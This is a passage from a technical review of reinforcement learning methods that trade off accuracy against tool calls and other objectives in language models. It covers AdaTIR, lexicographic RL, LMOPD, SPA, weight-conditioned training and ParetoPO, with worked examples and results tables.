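The guarantee covers correct rollouts one at a time, but training changes how often the model calls a tool at all. In the invented group of twenty, AdaTIR still slightly favours calling, which is right nine times out of ten. If calling is right only eight times out of ten, the advantages become:

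| Rollouts | Number | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, right | 5 | +1.39 |
| Unaided, wrong | 5 | −1.36 |
| One call, right | 8 | +0.08 |
| One call, wrong | 2 | −1.36 |

Every correct rollout has a positive advantage, but the average advantage is −0.21 for rollouts with a call and +0.01 for those without. The positive advantages of the eight successful rollouts with a call are too small to offset the negative advantages of the two that failed. Training on this group therefore moves the model towards answering without a call, although calling would make it right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

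The scores below compare AdaTIR with GRPO for correctness alone, on two Qwen2.5 models. Each score averages 16 attempts at every problem.

| Model and test | Correct, GRPO | Correct, AdaTIR | Calls, GRPO | Calls, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 26.3% | 29.2% | 2.52 | 1.63 |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 24.2% | 23.8% | 2.58 | 2.01 |
| 3B, AMC23 | 60.2% | 58.0% | 2.02 | 1.35 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 86.5% | 87.1% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
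| 7B, AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| 7B, AMC23 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the 7B model almost stopped using the interpreter and became slightly more accurate. On the harder competition problems of AMC23, both models' accuracy fell by more than two points. The 3.3-point gain on AIME 2024 equals one problem out of 30, though averaging over 16 attempts makes it somewhat more reliable than a single run.

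Fang and Sun also sorted the AdaTIR and GRPO models' failures by cause, excluding problems that both models got wrong. On GSM8K, 91.6% of AdaTIR's failures came from not using the tool on problems that exceeded the model's own precision, compared with 32.8% for the GRPO model. On the AIME problems, that share rose from 8.1% with GRPO to 26.5% with AdaTIR, while the share caused by confusing tool output fell from 57.7% to 38.2%. The AdaTIR model therefore calls the tool too rarely on some problems, even where its overall accuracy improved.

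A further experiment supports the cap. Fang and Sun compared the cap with adding the same difficulty-based penalty directly to the reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to one call per problem. The added penalty made the updates surge in size near step 1,100, after which training collapsed. It also cut calls per problem on AIME 2025 from 0.97 to 0.27 and accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%. The capped version made 0.70 calls per problem, and its accuracy stayed at 26.7%.

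### When fewer calls cost no accuracy

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model can use tools selectively and still perform well. This can be true of a particular model on particular questions if most of the calls that training removes were useless or harmful. *ToolGate* (2026) measured how common such calls are for an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The agent had to pick an answer just before and just after each call, based on what it had seen so far.

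| Effect of the call on the answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 11.8% |
| Right to wrong | 9.9% |
| No change between right and wrong | 78.3% |

A thousand such calls would correct 118 wrong answers and make 99 correct ones wrong. Removing all of them would lose a net 19 correct answers, while removing only the harmful ones would gain 99. A model in this position could make far fewer calls and also become more accurate. But these figures cover only the immediate effect of each call, and some calls that changed nothing may have led to a useful one later.

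*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compared image agents with and without tools and found that tools gave no consistent advantage across task types. Few problems could be solved only with tools. On benchmarks where tools make so little difference to accuracy, the call rate can fall from 98% to 2% and leave accuracy intact. That result is good evidence that standard GRPO had produced many needless calls, but such benchmarks contain too few questions that require a tool to show whether Metis would call one whenever it should.

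Even on image tasks, a model can come to favor answering without tools too early in training. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a model that could either reason in text alone or zoom in on parts of an image. When one of the training constraints was switched off from the first step, the text-only mode became dominant early, and the model did worse at perceiving fine detail.

Search calls are harder to cut without losing accuracy, because a model often can't work out a missing fact by reasoning. Fang and Sun also applied AdaTIR to Search-R1 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Average calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3% across seven question sets. They suggest that factual questions need outside knowledge more than mathematical problems need code, and that they stopped training too early for the signal to use fewer calls to take full effect. The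 first explanation fits OTC's larger accuracy losses on questions that link two facts, where few calls were redundant.

Training a model to make fewer tool calls can also improve its unaided answers. When Fang and Sun took the code interpreter away from both models, AdaTIR beat the GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. A model that calls tools less often gets more practice at solving problems alone, so p can rise during training and some calls that were useful at the start become unnecessary. This is much more plausible for arithmetic and algebra than for the date of an obscure treaty, which a model can't learn through practice at answering unless the date is in the training data.

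## Does a strict order work with more than two objectives?

Developers often want more than correct answers and few tool calls, such as sound reasoning, a checked result and a short response. To combine these five objectives in a weighted sum, they have to choose four relative weights, while a strict order only requires them to rank the objectives by importance.

A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if each weight is large enough that all the lower objectives together cannot outweigh it. With five objectives scored from 1 to 10, weights of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 achieve this for every pair of finished answers. But random variation in the first objective then hides differences in the last, just as it can hide a very small penalty for tool calls. Lexicographic reinforcement learning avoids such weights by handling the objectives one at a time.

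### Optimising one objective after another

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) define the goal as a process of elimination. The process starts with all possible policies and keeps those with the highest expected reward on the first objective. Among these, it keeps the ones that do best on the second, and so on down the list. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an algorithm for ordered objectives in 1998. Skalse and colleagues treat that algorithm as a special case of their own, one that has no tolerance for small differences.

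Exact ties in accuracy are rare, and without a tolerance for small differences, sampling noise usually hides the ones that exist. Suppose a model is right exactly 90% of the time whether it searches or answers from memory, so the choice should depend on cost. The training algorithm has to estimate both rates from samples. After 100 attempts of each kind, the counts of right answers are equal only about 9% of the time, and after 10,000 of each, only about 1%. Otherwise, one option appears more accurate by chance, and the algorithm chooses it without considering cost. A third objective affects the choice only when the options tie on both objectives above it.

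The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues therefore keep every action whose estimated value is within a tolerance τ of the best. They prove that one family of these algorithms reaches the strict optimum if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions, on any objective and in any situation. They presumably mean the smallest gap between actions that aren't tied. Read literally, the condition would rule out ties, which are gaps of zero, and without ties the second objective would never matter. They concede that developers generally can't know in advance how small τ must be.

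For any other tolerance τ, the proof gives a weaker guarantee. The shortfall on the first objective is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 the limit is 0.2, because a loss of up to 0.01 per step adds up over about twenty steps. The same limit holds for the second objective, but the result doesn't cover a third.

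Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, do prove a limit for every objective, but it gets looser down the list. They study bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only the rewards of that option. Let w be the most that a lower objective can gain per unit lost on the objectives above it. The limit on the learner's total shortfall on objective i is then proportional to

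1 + w + w² + … + w^(i−1)

For w = 2, this factor is 1 for the first objective, 3 for the second and 31 for the fifth. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the guarantee becomes weak when a small loss on a higher-ranked objective allows a large gain on a lower-ranked one, as happens with tool calls. In the invented set of 100 questions, searching selectively instead of always saves 50 calls and loses 5 correct answers, so w is at least 10.

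In one experiment, Skalse and colleagues trained agents to drive through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as the first objective and reaching the destination as the second. The agents caused about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random, but they did learn to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that the algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first objective is too difficult. For tool calls, the equivalent is a model that stops searching on questions it always gets wrong. That seems sensible, but the same behavior is less reassuring in driving, where failing at the first objective means collisions.

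### Slack and thresholds

Two common ways to loosen a strict order are slack and thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate them with a journey. A traveller who allows slack accepts any route that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest one, while one with a threshold accepts any route that takes at most 30 minutes.

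On a single question with at most one call, allowing slack is equivalent to setting a penalty per call. If the developer allows a slack of τ on the chance of being right, answering from memory is acceptable whenever q − p is at most τ, and the model then answers from memory because that avoids a call. It calls the tool only if q − p > τ, which is the earlier rule with α = τ. A developer who chose a strict order to avoid setting an exchange rate between correctness and tool calls therefore still sets one by choosing τ.

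When the number of calls can vary, slack trades accuracy for calls in a rather odd way, because a policy may give up the full τ of accuracy to save one call but no more than that to save fifty. Slack can also make comparisons circular. Suppose policy A is right 90% of the time with three calls, B 88% with two and C 86% with one, and the slack is 3 points. B beats A and C beats B, because each pair is within the slack and the policy with fewer calls wins. But A beats C, because it is 4 points more accurate, so no set of scores can fit all three preference pairs.

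Thresholds avoid such circles because they cap each policy's score separately, before any comparison, so accuracy above the threshold doesn't count. Here are the resulting choices among the four invented search policies at different thresholds.

| Correct answers required, out of 100 | Policy chosen |
|---|---|
| Up to 60 | Never search |
| 61 to 75 | A tie between coin-toss and selective searching |
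| 76 to 85 | Selective searching |
| 86 or more | Always search |

In the second row, the ten extra correct answers from selective searching don't affect the ranking, because both policies reach the threshold. If no policy reaches it, the number of calls never affects the ranking. The developer therefore has to know roughly what accuracy is possible before picking a threshold. Slack doesn't require this knowledge, but Tercan and Prabhu report that an earlier method is proven to converge only for slacks that are generally too tight to express what users want.

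Tercan and Prabhu also find that, with thresholds, algorithms that learn the value of each action do badly when the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route taken. Answering a question with a search engine has this structure, because the model makes calls along the way and its answer is judged only at the end. Their own method instead adjusts the policy directly. Each update improves the most important objective still below its threshold, after they remove any part that would harm more important objectives.

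### Sending each attempt to a specialist

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (LMOPD), apply a similar idea to language models. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In LMOPD the student makes its own attempts at a problem, and the order of the objectives decides which teacher corrects each attempt:

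1. Developers train several specialists from the same starting model, each on a different reward. One specialist can serve more than one objective.
2. The student attempts each problem eight times, and every attempt gets a score on every objective.
3. A program checks the objectives in order of priority. An attempt fails a reward with a fixed maximum, such as correctness, if it scores below that maximum. It fails a continuous reward, such as conciseness, if it scores below the average of the eight attempts.
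4. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities towards a blend with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher and 0.1 on the student. If the attempt passes every check, the student is its own teacher and hardly changes.

Unlike GRPO, LMOPD can learn from a problem on which all eight attempts are wrong, because it sends them all to the correctness teacher.

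Choosing the teacher isn't enough to protect the higher-priority objectives, because a conciseness teacher might discourage steps that make answers correct. Jang and colleagues therefore compare the teachers' corrections at each token. A correction lists how much a teacher would raise or lower the log-probability of each possible next token relative to the student, adjusted so that the changes average zero. If two corrections point in opposing directions, the method removes the opposing part of the lower-priority one. In the following invented example, the student gives equal probability to three next words.

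| Next word | Correctness teacher | Conciseness teacher | Conciseness, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "check" | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| "so" | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| "done" | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

The products of the two teachers' numbers in each row add up to −2 + 0 − 1 = −3. This sum is negative, so the corrections conflict. The squares of the correctness teacher's numbers add up to 2, so the method adds 3/2 times the correctness column to the conciseness column, which brings the sum of products to zero. The student no longer learns to write "done", but it still learns to write "check" less often, although the correctness teacher would make that word more likely. This can happen because the method protects the correctness teacher's correction as a whole, not each word.

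When there are several higher-priority teachers, the method goes through them once, starting with the most important. A later step can bring back a conflict with an earlier teacher, so the most important teacher can lose some of its protection.

### What the student learned

Jang and colleagues tested LMOPD on a Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They evaluated it on problems from three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025), with 50 attempts at each problem. Their main measure is retained gain, which is 0% for the starting model and 100% for the best specialist for an objective.

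In the smaller experiment, correctness ranked first, then reasoning quality as scored by another language model, then conciseness. One "capability" teacher covered the first two objectives, and a second teacher covered conciseness.

| Model | Correct | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Averaged parameters, capability weighted 2 to 1 | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% |
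| Gated reward | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% |
| Capability teacher alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |

The gated reward is 0 for a wrong answer and the average of the three scores for a right one. With equal weights, GDPO did far worse than the table shows. Average response length fell from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Jang and colleagues used GDPO with a conciseness reward that also applied to short wrong answers. They didn't test GDPO with a gate, the combination that worked best for Liu and colleagues.

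LMOPD kept the whole gain on the top two objectives, but this is less impressive because it improved conciseness only slightly, as the last row of the table shows. The capability teacher alone had 39.2% of the conciseness gain, and LMOPD added less than eight percentage points, about the same as shortening an 11,300-token response by 200 tokens.

The conciseness teacher was rarely used. Jang and colleagues report that only 0.6% of attempts needed a check against a higher-priority teacher. In this experiment, only attempts sent to the conciseness teacher need that check, so it must have corrected about 120 of the 20,480 training attempts. The likely reason is the reasoning score, since the judge's instructions reserve full marks for rare "textbook" solutions. If an attempt had to get full marks before its length mattered, almost none would reach the conciseness teacher, and the student would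 mostly learn to copy the capability teacher.

The larger experiment had five objectives and four teachers. The order was correct answers, correct reasoning, verification (whether the response checks its answer), efficiency (whether it avoids dead ends) and conciseness.

| Model | Correct | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
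| LMOPD without removal of conflicts | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random teacher, no removal of conflicts | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Gated reward | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Averaged parameters, correctness weighted double | 30.5% | 63.5% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoning teacher alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |
| Verification teacher alone | 79.7% | 124.4% | 100% | −58.5% | −44.3% |

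LMOPD retained about 90% of the gain on the top two objectives. Among the other methods, the gated reward retained the most on correct answers (57.1%), and averaging parameters retained the most on correct reasoning (63.5%). LMOPD's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the gated reward and 71.1% for the starting model.

Both parts of the method seem to matter. Assigning teachers at random left the student less accurate than at the start, even though it learned from the same four teachers. Removing conflicts raised the retained accuracy gain from 54.0% to 90.6%, but this compares one training run of each kind, and the margins of error are 13 to 15 points.

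The gated reward is a weaker baseline than it could have been. It averaged the reasoning scores, so it did not rank the lower objectives against each other. The model trained on it also had 300 steps in total, whereas LMOPD trained four teachers for 300 steps each and then a student for 80.

The teachers are a harder test of a strict order. It would rank the reasoning teacher above LMOPD, because the teacher gets 75.2% of answers right and LMOPD gets 74.8%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it would be reasonable to call it a tie, but that means allowing slack. With one point of slack on accuracy, the verification teacher also qualifies, at 74.3%. It then beats LMOPD by 2 points on correct reasoning, the next objective, and by 15 points on verification. Jang and colleagues leave the teachers out of the ranking because the teachers aren't combined models. But LMOPD's clear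 advantages over these two teachers are in efficiency and conciseness, the last two objectives, so a developer who prefers LMOPD for those reasons isn't following a strict order.

Jang and colleagues call LMOPD a local heuristic and claim no guarantee that it finds the best policy under the order. They trained the two-teacher version three times, and its retained accuracy gain ranged from 89% to 120%. Every other result comes from a single run, on a proprietary model and in mathematics only. They also warn that strict routing can leave later teachers with few attempts to correct. If half of all attempts pass each check, the teacher for the fifth objective corrects only one attempt in 32.

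Nobody has reported a test of LMOPD on tool calls, but its routing rule could discourage useful searches. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time from memory and always right after a search, and it searches half the time. Of 100 attempts, 15 are wrong and go to the correctness teacher, 35 are right without a search and change little, and 50 are right after a search and go to the thrift teacher. Most corrections would then discourage a search that adds 30 points of accuracy. LMOPD would prevent this by removing conflicts if the correctness teacher searches more often than the student. When the only choice is between searching and answering, two corrections either agree or directly oppose each other, so the method would remove the thrift teacher's correction completely. If the correctness teacher searches less often than the student, both teachers discourage searching, so the method would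 leave the thrift teacher's correction in place.

### Harmlessness before helpfulness

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026), short for Self-Priority Alignment, builds a strict order into preference pairs instead. It puts harmlessness above helpfulness for questions about subjects such as self-harm, and honesty above helpfulness for another set of questions. The model produces its own training data. It writes three or five responses to a prompt, scores each from 1 to 10 on both objectives, and then writes an improved response. Huang and colleagues keep the prompt only if the improved response beats all the others on both scores, and drop prompts whose scores vary too much.

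In each pair, the more harmless response wins, and helpfulness decides only if the two are equally harmless. Their scores must also differ by a minimum total. The improved response is better on both objectives, so pairs that include it involve no conflict. The order therefore matters only in pairs of ordinary samples, which are three of the six possible pairs when there are three ordinary samples and one improved response.

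Huang and colleagues add each response's two scores and give more weight in training to pairs whose totals differ more. In the three invented pairs below, the harmlessness score comes before the helpfulness score.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference between totals |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 5 and 5 | 6 |
| 9 and 4 | 5 and 8 | 0 |
| 9 and 2 | 8 and 10 | 7 |

The second pair has no influence on training, although the preferred response is four points more harmless. The third pair has the most influence, although the preferred response is only one point more harmless and eight points less helpful. The order determines which response is preferred, but a plain sum of the two objectives determines how much the pair influences training. When the objectives conflict, they can cancel out in the sum, which leaves the pair with no influence.

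Huang and colleagues prove that a score of λ × harmlessness + helpfulness reproduces the strict order if λ is large enough. For whole-number scores up to 10, their formula requires a λ above 20. The proof covers finished responses and uses a different loss from the one in training. When outcomes are uncertain, such a score still trades some harmlessness for helpfulness, just as a very small penalty per tool call still trades some correctness for fewer calls. With λ = 21, accepting a 4% chance of losing one point of harmlessness to gain one point of helpfulness raises the expected score.

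They tested SPA on Llama 3.1 8B with two collections of risky prompts, SafeRLHF and WildGuard. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10.

| Training | SafeRLHF: harmless | SafeRLHF: helpful | WildGuard: harmless | WildGuard: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA's pairs with DPO | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.35 | 5.93 |
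| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

SPA improved both scores on both collections, and most people would pick it from this table. A strict order that puts harmlessness first would instead select the DPO version on SafeRLHF and the fine-tuned model on WildGuard. On SafeRLHF, that means giving up 1.34 points of helpfulness for 0.06 points of harmlessness. Huang and colleagues themselves compare SPA with other methods using weighted averages in which harmlessness counts 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. The DPO version overtakes SPA on SafeRLHF only when harmlessness counts more than about 22 times as much.

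The strict choice also depends on the judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the responses, SPA was the most harmless on both collections. Claude gave the fine-tuned model 7.46 for harmlessness on WildGuard, while GPT-4o gave it 9.79. Because a strict order decides on even the smallest difference in its first objective, a difference that comes from the judge can change the choice.

### A reward that falls when a proposal improves

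A reward can be called lexicographic without enforcing a strict order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a method for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research proposals. A judge marks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks and a sound method. The other four are secondary and cover layout, writing, innovation and length.

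As printed, the reward is the number of primary criteria met if that number is at least four, and otherwise the total number of criteria met, primary and secondary. The stated purpose is to stop secondary criteria from diluting the reward once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones. Here are the rewards for proposals that meet all four secondary criteria.

| Primary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|
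| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria earns 7, and meeting a fourth lowers its reward to 4. A perfect proposal earns 5, the same as one that meets a single primary criterion. The explanation in the text matches the formula, so this doesn't look like a misprint, though the software may have used a different formula. Awarding five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would give the intended order, because four secondary points could not make up for a missing primary criterion.

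After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals still met more of the five primary criteria than the untrained model's, with an average of 3.2 compared with 2.7. *EvoIdeator* attributes its weaker results on length and innovation to the priority of the primary criteria. But an average of 3.2 suggests that many proposals met fewer than four, and below four every criterion counts equally toward the reward. Training used a different judge model from this test, so the counts during training may have been higher. If they were, more proposals would have reached the point where the printed reward drops.

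## Who should set the price of a call, and when?

In most methods so far, the developer settles the trade-off before anyone uses the model, by picking a penalty, a slack or an order of priority. Everyone who later runs the model gets the same behaviour. This works for a company that trains a model for its own use, but less well for other users, because the same search can cost one user much more than another.

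Suppose a search raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 95%. A student with a free search engine might set α, the price of a call, at 0.05, and a firm that pays for each query to a commercial database might set it at 0.30. The search adds 0.15 correct answers per question, so the student should search and the firm shouldn't. A model trained at any price below 0.15 searches for both, and the firm loses the equivalent of 0.15 correct answers per question. A model trained at any price above 0.15 searches for neither, and the student loses 0.10.

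Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that training a separate model for every price soon becomes impractical. If weights are rounded to one decimal place, two objectives have 11 possible weightings, three have 66 and five have 1,001.

Developers also have reasons to fix the price in training. *Preference Orchestrator* argued that users often can't say what weights they want. And a developer can test one price thoroughly before release, whereas each additional setting is in effect another model to test.

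### Writing the weights into the prompt

Gupta and colleagues train a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. At each step, the training program draws weights at random and writes them above the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3". The model writes two responses, and a separate reward model scores them on each objective. The program labels the response with the higher weighted total as preferred and uses the pair in an ordinary DPO update. The same two responses can therefore be ranked either way, depending on the weights.

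For tool calls, labels that record only which of two responses wins would discard most of the information in the weights. Let w be the weight on correctness and 1 − w the weight on avoiding a call. A correct answer without a call (nc) scores 1, a correct answer with a call (tc) scores w, a wrong answer without a call (nw) scores 1 − w, and a wrong answer with a call (tw) scores 0. Only the ranking of tc and nw depends on w, and it changes at w = 0.5. A prompt that gives correctness 60% of the weight would therefore train the model exactly as one that gives it 90%, although these weights correspond to penalties of λ = 0.67 and λ = 0.11.

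Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum keeps that information, because it uses the size of the reward as well as which answer wins. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in a method called Multi-Objective Control (MOC). They trained Llama models on eleven weightings of two objectives and compared the results by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the graph covered by points that at least one of a method's results matches or beats on both. For humour and helpfulness, MOC scored 14.2, compared with 6.8 for the best alternative, which trains a separate model for each weighting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead was smaller, at 10.2 to 9.3.

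The separate models covered only five weightings, which limits the area they can reach. Both they and MOC followed the order of the weights perfectly, so MOC's advantage is in the quality and spread of its results. MOC also kept the right order on new weightings, though these all lay between the ones used in training.

One part of MOC would suit tool calls badly. As well as maximising the weighted sum of rewards, it penalises average rewards that differ too much from the weights, so a prompt with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 pulls the two rewards towards 0.7 and 0.3. This keeps humour and helpfulness in proportion, but applied literally to accuracy with a weight of 0.7, it would pull a model that is right 95% of the time towards being right 70% of the time.

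Training a model that takes weights as input also requires choosing how often to use each weighting. Lee, Cho and Park (*Which Preferences to Train On?*, 2026) found that no fixed choice worked everywhere. Of three fixed ways to sample the weightings, concentrating on balanced ones gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the sampling during training. It alternates between shifting probability towards the weightings on which the model currently scores lowest and training the model on the new mix.

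Lee and colleagues compared methods on three pairs of objectives, and MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume. It took 8.95 GPU hours, against 101.94 for eleven separate models. The model's response to weights also seems to generalize. On a pair of objectives outside its training, changing the weights moved its responses over a range four to five times as wide as for the untrained model.

However, a low score doesn't always show that training has neglected a weighting, because some weightings have no good response. Both MOC and MAESTRO also dealt with qualities such as humour and harmlessness, which a model can adjust by degrees within a response. In contrast, a model either searches or doesn't, and the right choice depends on whether it can answer correctly without searching.

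### A policy that no weight selects

He and colleagues also object to weighted sums in general, because these can miss policies on the Pareto front. The three invented policies below show how. Thrift is 1 for a policy that never searches and 0 for one that searches on every question. The last three columns give accuracy minus λ times the share of questions with a search.

| Policy | Accuracy | Thrift | λ = 0.30 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.40 |
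|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always search | 0.95 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B: never search | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: search on half the questions | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.585 | 0.56 |

Each of the three is better than each of the others on one objective, so all three are on the front. But no value of λ gives C the highest score, because C beats A only if λ is above 0.38 and beats B only if λ is below 0.32. A user whose budget covers searches on half the questions would have to choose one of the extremes, A or B.

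A good reply to this is to toss a coin before each question and follow A on heads and B on tails. The average accuracy is then (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775, with a thrift of 0.5. This makes as many searches as C and is right more often, so C is no longer on the front once coin tosses are allowed. In general, mixing two policies gives every point on the straight line between them. A policy below that line chooses its searches worse than chance would, so little is lost if training can't find it.

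A smaller problem is that someone who wants exactly half the searches can't get them by adjusting λ, and needs to set a limit on the number of searches instead. At λ = 0.35, A, B and every mixture of them score 0.60, and at any other value either A or B scores highest.

Hypervolume has a different bias. Measured from zero accuracy and zero thrift, B covers an area of 0.60, and C adds 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. A adds nothing, because its thrift is zero. A method therefore scores higher for finding C, even though tossing a coin to choose between A and B does better than C. It gains nothing for finding A, the policy that a developer who puts correctness first would choose.

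### Better training at a fixed price

Two other methods take the weights as given and try to get better results from training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from separate preference pairs for each objective. For summaries, one set of pairs labels the better summary as preferred and the other labels the shorter one, and the labels disagree in 60% of cases. Each set produces its own change to the model's parameters. The usual approach takes a weighted average of the two changes, which can make the model worse on the less important objective.

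The RACO method adds a correction towards the objective that would gain least. Without a limit, the correction can overshoot. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, it may consist mostly of the change that favours the second objective. RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at that objective's weight, so the second objective's share here is at most 0.2. On summaries, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO improved both quality and conciseness, while the methods it was compared with generally improved only quality.

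The evidence is weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO won 43% to 79% of comparisons across 24 tests, and less than half in 6 of them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would be too few to distinguish 47% from 53%.

RACO still needs a price. According to its convergence proof, it can settle only where the ordinary weighted loss would also stop changing. It may take a better route, or reach a better stopping point if there are several, but the weights still determine which losses are acceptable.

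Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, apply multi-objective training directly to tool calls. Their method, ParetoPO, has two stages. The first trains on a weighted sum of correctness and thrift, multiplied by a factor that grows when training extends the hypervolume. (If every rollout in a group had the same factor, it would cancel out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it has to vary within groups to have any effect.)

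The second stage sorts the rollouts for each question into ranks. The first rank contains those that no other rollout beats, the second those that only first-rank rollouts beat, and so on. A rollout's advantage depends mainly on its rank, and the weights can only adjust it within that rank. In a group with one rollout from each basic category, nc comes first, tc and nw share the second rank, and tw comes last. Like the two rules about correctness and cost, ParetoPO's ranking doesn't put tc and nw in order, so the weights decide between them. With 0.6 of the weight on correctness, tc comes out ahead. With 0.2, nw comes out ahead if one call lowers the thrift score by more than a quarter.

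Thrift depends on how far a rollout's number of calls is, above or below, from the fewest calls in any correct rollout so far. If no rollout has yet answered a question correctly without a search, a wrong answer without a search (nw) therefore loses on thrift as well as correctness, and a correct answer with a search (tc) beats it on both. A single lucky guess without a search permanently ends this protection, because the minimum can only fall, as in OTC.

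On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO answered 48.0% of questions correctly with 0.9 searches per question, compared with 44.4% and 1.0 for OTC. On competition mathematics, ParetoPO also usually improved accuracy while making fewer tool calls. Li and colleagues infer that the older methods had not reached a strong trade-off between accuracy and tool use, which fits the evidence that many of their calls were useless. However, the OTC result on Natural Questions matches the one in the original OTC paper, so it probably comes from there, and differences in setup may explain part of the gain.

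ParetoPO still produces one operating point per training run. These are the results for five weightings, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500 and the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions.

| Weight on correctness | MATH500: correct | MATH500: calls | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 0.6 | 41.3% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2% | 0.8 | 47.5% | 0.8 |
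| 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 47.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 1.0 |

The highest weight on correctness didn't give the most correct answers on either test. The differences between the last four rows could be chance, but they show that a weight is a poor guide to the accuracy it will produce. Li and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.6. A developer who follows that advice is setting the price by scores on these benchmarks rather than by what a search costs anyone.

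### A budget for each task and a tag for each user

Ye and colleagues developed CARE-PO after finding many removable calls in attempts at GAIA. The method separates how many calls a task needs, which doesn't depend on the user, from how much accuracy a call has to add to be worth making, which does. A single penalty combines the two.

CARE-PO has a judge model set a call budget for each training task before training starts. The judge reads a successful attempt at the task and reduces it to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes the budget, B. A second prompt tells the judge to assume that the budget is too low and to raise it if the steps aren't coherent. The judge also lists the facts that the attempt had to find. The 300 training tasks have budgets of three to five calls, although the original attempts used seven to twelve. The budget stays fixed throughout training, so a lucky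 guess can't lower it.

The reward is the value of the result multiplied by an efficiency factor:

- value = 1 for a right answer, or b × c for a wrong one
- efficiency = 1 + λ × tanh(γ(1 − u))
- u = calls / B + (1 − c)

Here c is the share of the listed facts that the attempt found, and an exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two calls. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Ye and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the efficiency factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

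Those limits keep every failure below every success. A right answer earns more than 1 − λ = 0.5, however many calls it took. A wrong answer earns less than b(1 + λ) = 1.5b, however few. The order therefore holds for every task if

b < (1 − λ) / (1 + λ) = 1/3

The highest value of b in CARE-PO is 0.30, so no wrong answer can earn more than 0.45.

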